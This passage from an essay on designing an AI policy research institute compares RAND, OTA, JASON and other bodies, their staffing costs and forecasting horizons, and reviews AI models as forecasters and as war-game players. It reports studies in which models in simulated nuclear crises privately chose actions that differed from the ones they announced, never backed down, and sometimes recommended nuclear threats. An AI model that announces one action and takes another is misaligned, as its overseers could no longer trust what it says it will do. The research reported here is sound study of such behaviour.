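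In the same issue, Adler (1992) applied this to American arms control experts. The US government adopted their ideas as the basis for negotiations with the Soviet Union, which led to the treaty limiting missile defences. Adler found that the experts were several factions with some common ground against shared opponents. Wallsten may therefore be asking for more agreement on vocabulary than governments need to negotiate.

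The theory has limits. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) criticized researchers for mostly studying groups of scientists, one case at a time. Haas himself thought the distribution of power strongly affects how far governments follow experts. One study in his collection, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on subjects away from political fights, which would exclude chip exports and military AI.

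An AI body should probably still publish its theories and methods, and keep confidential only the data it could not get without promising confidentiality. Soviet readers could read Schelling's arguments because he published them, and an American paper on stable competition in AI can persuade people in Beijing only if they can read it. Readers would not see all the data, but printing reviewers' criticism alongside each study, as the Health Effects Institute does, would partly make up for that.

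### One powerful reader or many

Marshall could take an idea straight to the defense secretary, but a later secretary closed the office with a memorandum. OTA had 535 potential readers in Congress, most of whom had little reason to defend it. Russell Peterson's priorities for OTA ranged from uses of technology in space to its effects on inflation and employment, according to *Office of Technology Assessment*. These were closer to the original idea of giving Congress early warning, but the committees wanted help with their own work.

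A body can choose one reader for each study without depending permanently on any of them. For a study of chip exports, it could ask the official who writes the rules what would change their mind, brief that official first, and publish afterwards. For a study of military AI, it would choose a different first reader.

AI makes this harder because the government does not own most of the technology. The Air Force could move its own B-47s, but company executives decide when to train and release most AI models. Some of the institute's most important readers would therefore work for the companies that Wallsten hopes will fund it. This is a better reason for an endowment than the general danger of having one sponsor.

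### How much the comparison can show

There are only six cases, excluding RAND's new centre and Wallsten's proposal. Four either-or choices give 16 possible combinations, so at least ten have no example. CSET is also too young for its survival to count as success.

RAND's fame may make its design look better than it was. Suppose 35 of the more than 350 research nonprofits that had appeared in the United States by 1961 had a generous sponsor, mixed teams and some freedom to choose subjects, but only RAND became influential. The design would then have worked about 3 per cent of the time, which nobody could learn by studying RAND alone. Historians could test this by taking a random sample of those nonprofits and finding out what became of them.

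We also can't know what would have happened without these bodies. The Air Force might have moved its bombers back to the United States without Wohlstetter, and other physicists might have given the Pentagon much the same advice as JASON did.

FHI is the only one of the six outside the United States, but Wallsten's inventory includes other British bodies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the ethics of data and AI, began in 2018 with £5 million over five years from the Nuffield Foundation, which has continued to support it. The institute has its own board. The government's AI Security Institute recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and kept working after it was renamed. Both institutes had one main sponsor, which suggests that having a patient sponsor matters more than having several.

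The Institute for Fiscal Studies, which studies British taxes and public spending, costs about £12 million a year to run, more than Wallsten's institute would. Its success would fit Rhoten's advice to choose a definite problem. But none of these three bodies mainly studies what rival powers will do, and a comparable institute in China or India would be a much better test.

### Two staffing plans for $4.5 million

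Wallsten would spend $4.5 million a year on researchers. He allows $200,000 to $300,000 for a senior scholar and $100,000 to $150,000 for a postdoc, including benefits. Technical experts from AI companies cost more. The Federation of American Scientists reports that new PhDs at these companies often receive twice the pay cap for most federal workers. The cap was about $195,000 in 2025. At twice that, six weeks of a new PhD's time would cost about $45,000, or $50,000 with travel.

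The table compares two ways of spending the same budget, using the midpoints of Wallsten's salary ranges. One plan hires mostly senior resident staff, while the other has a small core staff and brings in technical experts for six weeks each, as JASON does.

| | Senior residents | Small core with part-time experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Senior scholars | 16 ($4.0m) | 6 ($1.5m) |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 4 ($0.5m) | 4 ($0.5m) |
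| Technical experts for six weeks | 0 | 50 ($2.5m) |
| **Total cost** | **$4.5m** | **$4.5m** |
| Months of research a year | 240 | 189 |

The small core gets about a fifth less research time than the residents but can consult 50 people who know how current systems work. If experienced engineers cost twice as much as new PhDs, it can afford only 25. A study like Wohlstetter's would occupy four of the core's ten permanent researchers for three years, so the core could run at most two at once, while the residents could run several.

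*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) proposes a part-time federal reserve of AI experts, because pay caps, slow hiring and rules about selling investments all deter people from joining the government. A private institute could hire faster, but it would still face conflicts of interest. An engineer with shares in an AI company has a financial interest in rules that would delay its next model, and a nondisclosure agreement may prevent the engineer from sharing the most useful facts.

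The small core is the better plan for an institute with one or two questions that depend on technical facts, such as whether inspectors could detect a forbidden training run. The experts could spend the summer looking for flaws in the core's draft, and academics on leave could replace some of the company staff at lower cost. Residents would be better value for a history of how governments have managed other technologies. Wallsten's own plan lies between the two, but the pay he proposes for visitors would attract professors more easily than engineers.

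### A ten-year programme for a technology that changes in months

A long research programme may produce answers about machines that nobody uses any more. If an important number doubles every six months, it will be eight times larger by the end of an 18-month study, which is about as long as a full OTA report took.

Early nuclear strategists also faced rapid change. Wohlstetter's team had barely finished its report on bombers when he warned that missiles would defeat the defences it recommended. The idea of protecting a second strike survived because it did not depend on a particular weapon. An AI body could similarly report the threshold at which its advice would change. If it found that an agreement to limit training was enforceable only while a dangerous model needed at least 10,000 chips, the visiting experts could check each summer whether such a model still needed that many, without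 repeating the whole study.

It would be unwise to rely on a forecast of when such a point will arrive. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the best forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In one of its examples, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are a small set of famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes.

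Forecasts of AGI are even harder to judge, since people disagree about what would count. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI, or similarly transformative AI, about a 28 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. The group's median date was around 2043. On those figures a ten-year programme was reasonable, but there was a substantial chance that much of its work would come too late. The sensible response is to keep the ten-year funding and publish something usable every few months, starting with the questions that governments will face first.

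### AI systems as analysts

AI may also do some of the work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies partly on extrapolation. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, supports the finding with a newer contest, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be chance. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points.

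Most strategic questions are conditional. For example, an official may want to know what China will do if the United States restricts chips, compared with what it would do otherwise. According to Alexander, AI systems did significantly worse on such questions about a year ago, and new tests are under way. Researchers are also using a computer strategy game to study cause and effect, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

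AI systems have done less well at predicting how people will react to a policy. *DOCKET* (2026) compared AI comments on proposed American regulations with real ones. Only 21 to 33 per cent of the AI's claims matched a point that somebody had made, though some of the others may have been good points that nobody else had thought of. About 5 per cent of the AI's claims opposed the proposal, compared with 30 per cent of human claims. Because they miss most of the opposition, the AI comments are of limited use to a regulator.

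Having AI systems argue does not seem to help much. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, asked models to predict whom AI policies would help or harm. Asking one model about all the affected groups together worked better than giving each group its own simulated spokesman. Letting the spokesmen revise their answers together changed the score by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison used old models, including GPT-3.5, so newer ones may do better.

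Agreement among models does not prove they are right. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) compares four leading models' scores for the European Union's Digital Markets Act on several subjects with those of a model calibrated to experts' scoring rules. On industrial policy, all four gave the act less than 5 out of 100, while the calibrated model gave it 39. On antitrust, the four gave it between 79 and 100, while the calibrated model gave it 50. The experts' rules are also a matter of judgment, but a body that used the four models instead would have got a very different assessment.

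In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran games closer to RAND's. Three models played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, choosing from a 30-step version of Kahn's escalation ladder. Each turn, they predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and privately chose an actual one, which could be different. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but in 329 turns none gave in or withdrew. Real leaders sometimes back down, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he removed Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962.

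Small changes to the game, such as adding a deadline, greatly affected how often each model won. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. A planner who had run only one kind of game would have misjudged both models.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) measured this instability on a larger scale in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country the models were advising, and asked every question five times. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for one model to 23 per cent for another. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or use most often when advising North Korea.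 That could reflect good judgment about North Korea's position or merely its reputation, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

Games with human players have weaknesses too. The emergency planners in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) were dissatisfied with ordinary tabletop exercises, and one felt they were dealing with "a kind of blank human". The planners found AI simulations useful alongside these exercises when the simulations were designed to fit their institutions and procedures.

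The main advantage of AI players is that researchers can run the same crisis hundreds of times and change one fact at a time, which RAND's two-hour games with busy officials rarely allow. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only after researchers have calibrated them against human reasoning. RAND could start by giving AI players the briefings from its Robot Insurgency game and comparing their advice with its notes from the four human groups. If the AI players and the human groups differed mainly in how readily they blamed China, for example, analysts would know to leave that judgment to people and could let AI explore the rest. An institute that did this successfully could hire fewer junior researchers and spend the money on more technical experts.
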